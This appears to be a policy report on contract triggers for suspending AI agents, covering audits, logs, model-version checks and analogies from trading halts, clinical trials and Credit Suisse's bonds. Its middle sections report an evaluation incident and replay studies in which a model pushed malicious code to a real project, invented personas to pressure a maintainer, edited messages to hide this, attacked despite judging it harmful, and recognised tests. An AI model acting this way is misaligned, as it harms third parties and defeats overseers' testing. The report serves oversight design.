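| Customer's audits of sampled work | Logs, plus the customer's own payment and phone records | About 100 staff hours for 400 cases, at 15 minutes each | Days to weeks | Depends on whether the customer wants to keep the agent |
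| Third-party evaluator | The model or its transcripts, sometimes with safeguards off | High, because specialists build the tests | Weeks to months | It may need the developer's goodwill to get access again |
| Affected people and whistleblowers | Their own experience, or a job at the vendor | Low, apart from checking what they report | Unpredictable | A claimant may want money, and an employee may fear dismissal or hold a grudge |

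Vendors can miss misbehaviour even when they are looking for it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a group of them. The company found the missing transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

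Anthropic disclosed its own mistake, and no outsider could have searched on that scale. But the fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months before it was found during preparations for an outside review. A customer should welcome a vendor's reports of problems, but give much less weight to a report that the vendor found none.

The customer's own audits are the best basis for most triggers, because they measure real work and need little help from the vendor. The auditor could number the day's finished cases and select 20 using a published formula and that evening's lottery numbers, so that neither side can choose cases that favor it. Either party could repeat the selection and get the same 20. The vendor should also see every case the auditor labels bad and have a couple of days to object.

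Third-party evaluators can get access that no insurer would get. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and with its hacking filters turned off (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). But the developer usually has to consent to that access and can attach conditions. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards when they investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. The customer and the vendor should therefore appoint the evaluator jointly, for a fixed term, so that neither can replace it after a bad result.

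People affected by a system find failures that nobody thought to sample. In New York, journalists asking ordinary questions discovered that the city's chatbot gave illegal advice. A vendor employee may be the only person able to tell the auditor that a colleague made a detector less sensitive, so the contract should forbid the vendor from using confidentiality agreements to stop its staff from talking to the auditor. One complaint or tip-off is rarely enough to suspend an agent, but it is a good reason to check particular records before they disappear.

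### Terms that make the records usable

An auditor needs a log of what the agent did, with the time, the model version, the instructions it received, each tool it used and the result. The log should be kept for longer than the slowest fault takes to show up. At the benefits agency, an agent with a bad-case rate of 2% might go undetected for about three months, and claimants' appeals can take longer, so a year would be a sensible minimum.

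Whoever keeps the log can also alter it. A simple safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file that changes completely if anyone edits a single character. If the agency sends the vendor the fingerprint of each day's log, the vendor learns nothing about any claimant but can tell if the agency later produces an altered log, because the fingerprints won't match. This method can't detect entries that somebody left out before calculating the fingerprint, so the auditor should still compare the log with bank and phone records.

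The contract should let the auditor sample any finished case without advance notice. If the vendor keeps the log and can't produce a case within two days, that case should count as bad, because otherwise the vendor would gain by losing its worst files. If the agency keeps the log, a missing case should count as clean, so that the agency doesn't gain by losing clean files.

Vendors need some protection when tests are secret, and GSA's clause provides little because it lets the government withhold the questions and the scoring method. A jointly appointed auditor could hold both and give the vendor a cryptographic hash of them before the test, so that any later change would be detectable. In a dispute, the auditor would show the contested questions to an independent expert and remove them from future tests.

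The duty to report changes gives the auditor the date of each change. If the vendor altered a filter on 3 May, the auditor can compare cases from before and after. The duty should cover instructions, filters, tools and monitoring software as well as the model, since any of them can change the count.

Automatic deletion has to stop once a threshold is met or either side gives notice of a dispute. Because a repair can destroy evidence of the fault, both parties should keep the logs, the settings and the detector's version, and the vendor should keep the model version available for tests even after taking it out of service.

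The parties can refer a dispute about the count to expert determination, in which a specialist they named in advance answers a technical question and both agree to accept the answer. English contracts commonly make the answer final except for fraud or obvious error. Expert determination suits a question such as "Did the agent have permission to open these five accounts?", which a software engineer with the log could settle in a few days. An expert is less suited to deciding whether the vendor was negligent or how much it owes. The parties can leave those questions to an arbitrator or a court while the agent stays suspended.

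### Zero retention and Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many banks, hospitals and law firms have bought AI services on a promise of zero data retention, under which the vendor doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. This protects clients' secrets but leaves the vendor with nothing to audit.

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic made an exception for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, requiring all inputs and outputs to be retained for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic's staff could read a conversation only if software had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing, and a log that reviewers could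 not alter recorded each access. According to AWS, customers had to agree to share data with the model's provider before they could use Fable 5 on Amazon's service.

Regulated companies objected because some would have had to tell all their clients that another company now held their data, and others had rules about who may read privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced an alternative, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, but the alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage.

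The Stack pointed out that the customer still has to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system reached public beta in November. In the meantime, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, eligible customers could use the models with zero retention on Amazon's service until 31 December 2026, for internal work only.

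Thirty days is too short for many contract disputes, though it may be long enough to catch an attacker. Suppose again that an update on 1 March makes the insurer's agent ignore a payment limit, and the insurer hears about it on 17 April. By then, the vendor has deleted its records from before 18 March, including all those from before the update that would show what changed. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps data for longer if it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires it, but a fee dispute with an insurer might not meet either condition.

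The insurer can avoid most of this trouble by keeping its own log. A zero-retention promise restricts only the vendor, so the customer can still record what it sends and receives. If the insurer buys through an integrator, it should check whose cloud account holds the log. The vendor then has to trust the customer's records, rather than the other way around, so daily fingerprints and a jointly appointed auditor are at least as valuable to the vendor as to the insurer.

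Claimants have a privacy interest too, since the log of an insurance agent's work contains many medical letters and bank details. To show an unauthorised action, the insurer needs only the time, the account, the tool and the permission list. It could keep those for a year and delete the full text of the letters after 90 days, unless the auditor has selected the case or someone has disputed it.

Retention can also expose a secret test. When the auditor sends its private attack prompts through the vendor's interface, the vendor may keep a copy for 30 days, and safety software tends to flag such prompts for human review. Anthropic promises not to train on business customers' data without explicit permission. A contract with any vendor should repeat that promise for the auditor's prompts and extend it to adjusting filters, because the vendor could otherwise use the prompts to block those particular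 attacks.

### Checking which model is running

All this evidence loses much of its value if the vendor tests one model and serves another. The simplest protection is version pinning, in which the contract names one exact version and the vendor may not replace it without the customer's consent. A product name is not specific enough, because a contract for "Claude Fable" could have meant three models within five months. Anthropic added Fable 5 to its list of covered models on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 31 August and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A pinned version may also become unavailable, as Fable 5 did that summer until Anthropic restored it.

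The contract should also specify the configuration. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against hacking and biological misuse. An auditor who tested one would learn only part of what a customer of the other needs to know.

With only a version label, the customer still has to trust the vendor about which version is running. The customer can have the auditor check this statistically, because models differ in how often they give particular answers. While the tested version is running, the auditor might ask it several thousand times to pick a number from one to ten, then record how often it picked each number. Later, the auditor repeats the test through the same interface and sees whether the frequencies have changed.

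Suppose the tested version picks seven 60% of the time, while a cheaper substitute picks it 40% of the time. The auditor can keep a score like the one in Wald's test, multiplying it by 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, after each seven and by 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, after any other number. If the auditor suspects a switch only when the score reaches 100, the risk of a false alarm is at most 1%. If the vendor has switched models, the score's natural logarithm rises by an average of 0.081 per query, so reaching 100 takes about 4.605/0.081, or 57 queries. If the substitute instead picks seven 55% of the time, the auditor needs about 900 queries.

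The calculation assumes that the auditor knows how the substitute typically responds. The auditor would need more queries or a wider range of prompts to detect an unknown substitute. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* caught two substitutions with fewer than 100 queries on average but missed a change of settings. So a customer can detect a crude swap with few queries but may well miss a subtle one.

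A dishonest vendor could recognise the number question and send it to the right model. The auditor should therefore use many prompts that resemble ordinary work, mix them with real traffic and replace them regularly. An alarm doesn't show that the service is worse, because the vendor may have repaired a filter. The sensible response is to ask the vendor for an explanation and repeat the original tests.

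### The UK institute's incident

Even when the customer has exactly the model that the evaluator tested, it may behave differently in real work than in tests. The UK institute's investigation of Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model does this.

In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure what the agents could do, the institute had turned off the developers' filters against hacking and left the agents connected to the internet. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

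In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The institute found no resulting harm.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute didn't notice it until 28 July, when a general security alert picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They had no monitor on the exercise itself, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. An evaluator that investigates its own test has an interest in the result, just as a vendor does, and here the institute had its own errors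 to explain as well as the behaviour of Anthropic's model. It arranged for METR to review the incident independently.

The edited messages also show why an auditor should copy evidence promptly, before anyone cleans it up. An agent can change or delete evidence on websites that neither party controls, and the institute later worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind.

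### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute then replayed the incident with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from that. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue.

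With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. It still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would be harmful. A customer therefore learns little about an agent's conduct by questioning it, and a vendor's demonstration that its model answers questions about rules correctly should not count as evidence that the model follows them.

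The researchers also built 100 simulated exercises to see how often eight models would attack outsiders. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code and, for the other runs, the main explanation in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
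| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because an attack looked too difficult. A customer that gave it better tools might get a different result.

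Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment (whether they act as intended) was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model but disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If two organisations that shared transcripts and discussed their findings can't settle a question about a model's motives, an insurer and its vendor shouldn't make a withdrawal trigger depend on one.

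Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more readily because it thought nobody could get hurt, so its 32% attack rate may overstate the danger in real use. The researchers still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated and attacked them.

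### What this means for triggers based on tests

A failed test deserves more weight than a passed one. If the agent takes an unauthorised action in a test, the insurer knows that it can and will do so in at least one setting. If the agent passes, it may be safe, or it may have recognised the test.

The difference matters most for the insurer's restart condition, which requires 1,000 test tasks with no unauthorised actions. Suppose the agent takes an unauthorised action in 1% of its real tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, its chance of passing is about 1 in 23,000. If it recognises nine in ten test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those, it has a 37% chance of passing and going back to work while still faulty.

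A longer test doesn't help much if the agent recognises nearly all of it. It is better to count real tasks and choose the sample after the agent has finished them, because the agent then can't know which ones the auditor will check. For a restart, when the agent has no live work, the auditor can replay old claims with their original letters and attachments, then supervise the agent on a small number of real claims.

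The auditor should also compare how often the agent fails in tests with how often it fails in live work. If it fails one test task in 1,000 but one real task in 100, the tests are too easy or the agent recognises them, and the insurer should stop relying on them in either case. Live work can also become harder to check. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Records of bank transfers and account permissions should stay reliable for longer, because they don't depend on what the agent writes about itself.

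## Automatic rule or human judgement

The contract can require software to cut the agent's access to live accounts automatically once the insurer's auditor confirms a fifth bad task. It can instead require the head of claims to order the cutoff, or only allow them to do so.

An automatic stop is the hardest to delay, whereas a manager with 600 claims pending can always find a reason to wait for next week's sample. However, the software reacts only to the indicator. If an agent stopped at every flag from a monitor as prone to false alarms as the benefits agency's, it would hardly ever work. Attackers can also exploit a predictable rule. If one attempt to open a forbidden account suspends the insurer's agent, anyone who can provoke that attempt with hidden text in a letter can shut down claims handling for the day.

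A duty to stop the system gives somebody time to check the record first. The head of claims might notice that the auditor had used last month's list of permissions, and avoid a needless stop. But that person may be asleep, on leave or worried about the department's budget, so the contract needs to set a deadline and name a deputy.

A bare right to stop is useful for events that the contract doesn't list. If the agent began adding threats to its letters, no indicator in the schedule would count them, so somebody would have to recognise the problem and act. But officials can leave such a right unused for a long time, as they did with Robodebt and New York's chatbot.

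OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a useful compromise because a person can still prevent a mistaken stop, but the agent stops if no one acts.

### Trading halts

US stock exchanges adopted automatic trading halts in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6% in one day. The present rule measures how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, has fallen from the previous day's close. Falls of 7% and 13% each halt trading across the country for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20% level applies.

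Trading halted at the 7% level four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The times and falls below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator wrote with advice from large trading firms.

| Date in 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | At the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
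| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened, when most of the index's 500 shares had not completed their opening auctions. An official with discretion might reasonably have waited for better data. But the index went on to fall much further, so the halt was not a false alarm.

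The same events allow a rough comparison with a manual stop. The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities by electronic message. CME, which runs the main futures market, halted its contracts by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in those minutes. CME's staff were already listening when the index reached 7%, because the organisers had opened the call beforehand, so a head of claims who learns of the auditor's count by email will be slower.

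Critics of trading halts worry about a magnet effect, in which traders who see a halt coming rush to sell before it and so trigger it. The best-known example is from China, which introduced halts at 5% and 7% in January 2016, the second of which closed the market for the day. The market hit both levels twice within four trading days, and the authorities suspended the scheme.

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at the 7% or 13% thresholds in the United States, and had no data on 20%. It noted that on 11 March 2020 the index fell to 6.07% below the previous close but did not reach 7%, and that on the four halt days it kept falling after trading resumed. The second observation is weak evidence, because a magnet effect concerns the speed of selling just before a halt. The WFE, the exchanges' trade association, examined trading in that period directly with detailed data and found that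 traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading right before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, however, observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold, though it cautioned that it was hard to tell what would have happened without one. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile immediately after reopening but that the halts encouraged people to buy the worst-hit shares.

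On balance the American halts seem to have done little harm, and probably some good. But exchanges and their trade association produced much of the favourable evidence, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left very little earlier trading to study.

The gap between thresholds may matter more than the thresholds themselves. When the US trading halts were first triggered, in October 1997, the second came soon after the first and closed the market for the day. Many people afterwards thought that the prospect of an early close had added to the selling. China's two thresholds were also close together, and the second also closed the market for the day. An AI contract that suspended the agent at five bad tasks and ended the contract at six would create a similar problem. Both sides would fight over whether the fifth task was bad, because one more would end the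 contract.

The exchanges have also had to reset their thresholds repeatedly. The original levels were fixed numbers of points on the Dow, equal to falls of 12% and 19% in 1988. Share prices then rose so much that by 1997 a fall of only 4.54% was enough to trigger the first halt, even though the exchanges had raised its threshold to 350 points. The exchanges switched to percentage falls of 10%, 20% and 30%, but these proved too high in May 2010, when the market dropped about 9% and recovered within minutes without a halt. They then adopted the present levels. A trigger of "ten blocked attempts a week" would go out of date in the same way if the insurer doubled the agent's work, so the schedule should use rates relative to the agent's workload and set a date for reviewing them.

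### Trial monitoring boards

Medical researchers give people more discretion. In a large trial, an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians reviews the results while the trial is running. The protocol, written before the trial starts, usually sets statistical boundaries for stopping, often with sequential tests like the benefits agency's. If the results cross a boundary, the committee normally recommends stopping, but another committee can reject that recommendation.

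*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing protocols, asks researchers to explain their stopping guidelines and state who makes the final decision. The arrangements vary considerably:

- *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, the protocol of a British trial of drugs to prevent blood clots, makes its boundaries for futility (no prospect of a worthwhile effect) non-binding. The monitoring committee can recommend a stop for safety without any statistical criterion.
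- *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges* describes a trial in intensive care with a boundary for deaths in hospital. If the two groups' death rates differ with a *P* value below 0.017, the statistician adjusts for how ill the patients were at the start. Only if the difference remains does the board learn which group had which treatment and consider recommending a stop.
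- *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, a cancer trial, has firmer conditions. The trial ends after the first 80 patients if fewer than half of those on the new treatment complete their surgery, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher than in the comparison group. Even here the steering committee has the final say.
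- *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)*, for stroke patients, holds that the right criteria "cannot be specified precisely". Its committee uses a difference of at least three standard errors as a guide.

A trial's monitoring board can agree that the trial should stop when results cross a preset boundary. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a US trial that gave more than 16,000 women either combined hormone therapy or a placebo, ended about three years early. The number of breast cancers had crossed the boundary, and a broader index of illnesses also indicated that the harms outweighed the benefits.

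In the CHARM trials of the heart drug candesartan, the board let the trials continue even though an early difference in deaths had crossed the boundary for stopping because the drug worked. By the end, the reduction in deaths was only 9% and on the edge of statistical significance. Early results that cross a boundary tend to exaggerate a drug's benefit, and an automatic stop would have led doctors to overestimate candesartan's.

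Discretion makes sense here because a stopped trial is hard to restart. The patients have scattered, and once the results are public, few people will accept the treatment that looks worse. Stopping boundaries also cover only one or two outcomes, while a board can consider side effects and new results from other trials.

The protocols contain a useful check on that discretion. In the cancer trial, the steering committee must tell the ethics committee whenever it does not follow the monitoring committee's advice. In the intensive care trial, rejecting advice to stop leads to a meeting with the monitoring board. Similarly, if an insurer's head of claims wants to keep the agent running after a fifth bad task, the contract could require them to give the insurer's risk committee written reasons the same day.

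Monitoring committees in trials keep interim results confidential so that nobody running the trial can react to them. This would be hard to copy in a vendor contract, because the vendor has to see each case the auditor labels bad to dispute it, and can therefore tell when the count is approaching the limit.

### Why Credit Suisse's bonds lost their value

Banks issue contingent convertible bonds, or CoCos, to absorb losses in a crisis. If a trigger is met, the bank converts the bonds into shares or, as at Credit Suisse, cancels them. Cancelling the debt increases the bank's capital. The numerical trigger for Credit Suisse's bonds was core capital below 7% of its risk-weighted assets.

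A numerical trigger can be easy to measure and still miss the failure it was meant to catch. On 19 March 2023, the Swiss financial regulator FINMA ordered the bank to cancel bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs, although its capital ratio was about 14%, twice the trigger level. The SNB's *Financial Stability Report 2023* reports no breach of capital requirements at any point in the crisis. The ratio was based on the bank's accounts, but customers worried about its future were withdrawing money so quickly that it was unlikely to survive without help.

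The bonds had a further trigger, called a viability event. FINMA (2023) reasoned that extraordinary government support counted as such an event, and that Credit Suisse had received this support through federally guaranteed emergency loans. FINMA also relied on an emergency ordinance that the Swiss government had amended the same day to authorise the write-down. ECGI, a network for research on corporate governance, notes that many bonds of this type combine a mechanical trigger with one that supervisors can activate.

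About 3,000 bondholders appealed. In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court revoked the order in the first of the cases (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). It held that no viability event had occurred, because the bank had enough capital and the state's help concerned only its liquidity, the cash it needed to meet withdrawals. The court also found the emergency ordinance unconstitutional in several respects.

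The dispute is largely about the wording of the clause. Bahar (2025), in *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law*, explains that the court interpreted unclear terms against the party that drafted them, so it required the state's support to be intended to improve the bank's capital. He thinks this ignores the loss of confidence, which would sooner or later have consumed the capital too. He adds that bondholders can hardly have been surprised, since the bonds were trading at around 30% of their face value before that weekend.

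Martino, Perotti and Vos (2026), in *The Swiss Job Undone*, blame the drafting of the clause, which they think Credit Suisse deliberately made narrow and confusing because investors accept lower interest on bonds that are less likely to be cancelled. The court acknowledged that the clause did not meet the requirements of Swiss law, but FINMA had let the bank issue the bonds without correcting it. A vendor has a similar incentive to make its withdrawal trigger hard to use, so the customer should draft the clause or at least test it before signing. For example, the two sides could separately write down whether each of three invented incidents would meet the trigger. If their answers differ, the wording needs more work.

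Kartasheva, Bolton and Jiang (2023) argue in *The Credit Suisse CoCo Wipeout* that FINMA set a healthy precedent with the write-down. FINMA has appealed the lower court's ruling on the write-down, and the case was still pending in October 2026. That month, Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) reported that Switzerland's highest court had upheld the cancellation of Credit Suisse bonuses. In the bonus case, the highest court criticised the same lower court for reading the law too narrowly. This may encourage FINMA, although the bond case also depends on the bonds' own terms.

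A company that sees a trigger approaching may try to avoid it. In 2016 Deutsche Bank's capital ratio came near the triggers of some of its bonds, and its shares fell more than 40% in two months. The bank offered to buy back about €3 billion and $2 billion of its debt to avert the trigger, according to ECGI. A vendor whose agent has four bad tasks might likewise try to hold down the count until the week ends.

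### What carries over to AI services

An AI agent shares some features with each of these cases, and the differences determine how far the insurer can copy them.

| | Trading halt | Clinical trial | Credit Suisse's bonds | Insurer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Minutes | Months or years | Days | Seconds for a payment, months for careless work |
| Indicator | An index updated every second | Deaths and illnesses, counted at intervals | A ratio from past accounts | Bank records, or a weekly audited sample |
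| Undoing the stop | Trading resumes after 15 minutes | Very difficult | Legally uncertain | Easy while the insurer has the same version and its data |
| Who bears the cost of stopping | Traders on all sides | Sponsor and future patients | Bondholders | Vendor, insurer's staff and waiting claimants |

Speed is the best argument for automation, as Knight Capital's losses showed. When the insurer is losing money quickly, it needs software that acts before anyone reviews the problem, but people have time to check a slow rise in wrongly rejected claims.

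The quality of the indicator limits how much of the decision to automate. Everybody agrees on the S&P 500's value at 9:34:13, but two claims handlers may disagree about whether rejecting a claim was a clear error. No index measures an agent's overall behaviour, and an audited error rate can look healthy while a new kind of failure develops, as Credit Suisse's capital ratio did before the bank collapsed. This is a reason to give a person the power to stop the agent even when no numerical threshold has been crossed.

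Reversibility favours the insurer. A vendor whose agent stops for two hours loses a small part of its fee, so it has less reason to sue than a bondholder who lost everything. Short, narrow stops can therefore be automatic even if some are mistaken. A human should always decide whether to end the contract or delete a customised model.

The burden of stopping an agent falls less evenly than that of a trading halt, which applies to all traders alike. Claimants bear much of the harm if the agent continues, while the vendor and the insurer both have an interest in keeping it running. This is a good reason to restrict the vendor's and the insurer's discretion.

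The insurer could reasonably combine automatic rules with human judgement. When bank records or the permission list show a severe event, software cuts the agent's access to payments at once, and the access stays cut unless a named official clears the event. When the auditor's count reaches the threshold, the head of claims must suspend the agent within two hours. The head of claims may also suspend the agent earlier for any serious reason, listed or not.

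Anyone with authority could then use their discretion to stop the agent sooner than the schedule requires, but keeping it running past a threshold would need written reasons and approval from the risk committee, and the exception would expire after, say, three days. This would sometimes stop a good agent unnecessarily, but that seems acceptable for a service that can restart the next morning.

### Why people with a right to stop do not use it

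**Sunk cost** is money already spent that no decision can recover. Suppose the insurer paid £2 million to install its agent. The agent now saves £60,000 a month, but its errors cost £90,000 a month. Keeping it loses £30,000 a month, however much it cost to install. The executive who approved the £2 million may still prefer to wait for it to improve rather than admit a mistake.

The simplest remedy is to have somebody who did not buy the agent, such as the chief risk officer, decide whether to keep using it. The report to that person should list only future costs and benefits. Some reasoning that looks like sunk-cost thinking is still sensible. If replacing the agent would cost another £1 million, the comparison should include that future cost.

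Dependence is a harder problem. An insurer that has replaced its claims handlers with an AI system has good reason to fear withdrawing it. The obvious remedy is to keep a fallback, but a fallback that nobody has used may not work.

The stock exchanges' data systems run tests of market-wide halts four times a year. The MWCB Working Group wanted major trading firms to take part in at least one and attest that they could process the messages and send orders afterwards. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt of March 2020. The Working Group attributed this partly to practice, though conditions were also calmer during that halt. The insurer could suspend its agent for one planned morning every quarter and have its staff handle the claims. It would learn how many people it needs and whether the vendor can cut access within two hours.

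Martino and colleagues believe that fear of litigation affected FINMA. In their view, doubts about its legal power were a major cause of its delay, and it acted only once it had the emergency ordinance. They argue that other supervisors have a rational reason to hesitate now that a court has struck down the write-down order. According to Bahar, Credit Suisse itself had sent an email on the day of the write-down stating that the bonds' terms did not allow it. A head of claims who receives a similar message from a vendor's lawyer may well decide to wait.

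Martino and colleagues recommend firmly establishing the power to act in advance, so that the regulated bank cannot redefine it. In an AI contract, the parties can also limit the cost of a mistake. If the insurer suspends the agent in good faith based on the auditor's count, and an expert later corrects that count, the insurer might owe only the fee for the lost days. At £3,000 a day, a five-day mistake would cost £15,000. The insurer should separately promise to cover its own staff against claims, so that the person ordering the suspension has no reason to consider personal liability. Fear of liability can also push people to act, since California is suing OpenAI for doing too little.

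A related worry is how a stop will look to outsiders. Credit Suisse could have saved about a billion francs a year by cancelling interest on its bonds, as their terms allowed. It kept paying, and the SNB notes that cancelling would have risked a bad reaction from investors and made borrowing even harder. An insurer may fear headlines about its rogue AI. A mandatory stop helps because it shows only that a count reached five, so outsiders need not read it as a manager's verdict on the whole system. Planned rehearsals also help by making short stops unremarkable.

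Under the doctrine of **waiver**, a customer that knows about a breach and carries on as usual may lose the right to end the contract over it. In 2009 the English Court of Appeal decided that the Post Office had lost this right against Tele2, a phone-card company that had failed to provide promised guarantees. The Post Office had continued with the contract for nearly a year before trying to end it. It lost the right even though the contract said that delay would not count as a waiver.

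A no-waiver clause is still worth having, but the insurer should not rely on it alone. Each time the insurer lets the agent continue past a threshold, it should tell the vendor in writing which rights it is reserving and until when. The schedule should also state that every audit is a separate test. Then, even if the insurer took no action over six bad tasks in March, five in June would give it a new right to suspend the agent, and the head of claims a new duty to do so.

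## Writing the trigger schedule

Suppose the benefits agency is in England and buys its agent from an integrator, which builds on a frontier developer's model. The schedule below has six triggers, and both sides appointed the auditor it mentions. The pound figures and sample sizes are illustrative.

| Indicator | Threshold | Who measures | Who decides | Deadline | Action | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
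| Order to pay more than £5,000 to an account not on the claimant's file | One | Agency's payment software | Duty officer; the software if the officer doesn't respond | One hour | Hold the payment at once; suspend the agent unless the officer clears the event | No repeat when the auditor replays the event in 300 variations |
| Unauthorised actions in 20 random cases a day | Four by the 36th case, five by the 82nd, six by the 128th, and so on | Auditor; a second auditor confirms | Head of benefits, who must act | Two hours after the auditor's notice | Suspend the agent | The agent passes the same test under supervision |
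| Valid claims wrongly rejected, for claimants writing in a second language and for others | A gap of 12 claims between samples of 600 from each group, checked quarterly | Auditor | Head of benefits, who must act | One working day | Caseworkers decide every proposed rejection | A gap below 12 in 600 new claims from each group |
| Undeclared model change | A score of 100 on the daily test prompts, or an unapproved version in the log | Auditor | Head of benefits, who must act | One working day for the vendor to explain | Caseworkers approve every action | Vendor declares the change; the agent passes the test for unauthorised actions |
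| Missing logs | A whole day's sample missing after two working days | Auditor | Nobody; access lapses | Noon the next day | Suspend the agent | Vendor delivers the logs, or the agent passes the test under supervision |
| Late report of a serious incident with the same model, at any customer | No notice within 24 hours of the vendor learning of it | Agency's contract manager | Risk committee | Two working days | Triple the audit; suspend if the incident could happen here | Vendor delivers a full report |

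The agency's ordinary payments rarely exceed £5,000, so the software will hold few legitimate large payments. A blocked order counts because the agent still tried to pay the wrong account. If 300 replays produce no repeat, the auditor can rule out a repeat rate above about 1%.

**Unauthorised actions.** The limits come from the agency's sequential test. The head of benefits must act without waiting for the vendor's objections, which an expert considers afterwards. Before a restart, caseworkers approve each of the agent's actions until it reaches one of the test's clearance points, such as 98 cases with no bad ones. That could take one day at 100 checks a day, and an agent that still got 4% of cases wrong would pass only about one time in 20.

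**Gaps between groups.** If both groups have a true error rate of 2%, a gap of 12 will appear by chance in about 2% of quarters. If the rates are 5% and 2%, the auditor will catch the difference about 85% of the time. The agent can keep approving claims, because stopping it entirely would send everyone back to caseworkers who may be no fairer.

**Model changes.** Because an alarm may be harmless, the agent goes back to supervised work and isn't suspended.

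**Missing logs.** A single missing case counts as bad in the test for unauthorised actions. If a whole day of logs is missing, an official has no record from which to judge what happened.

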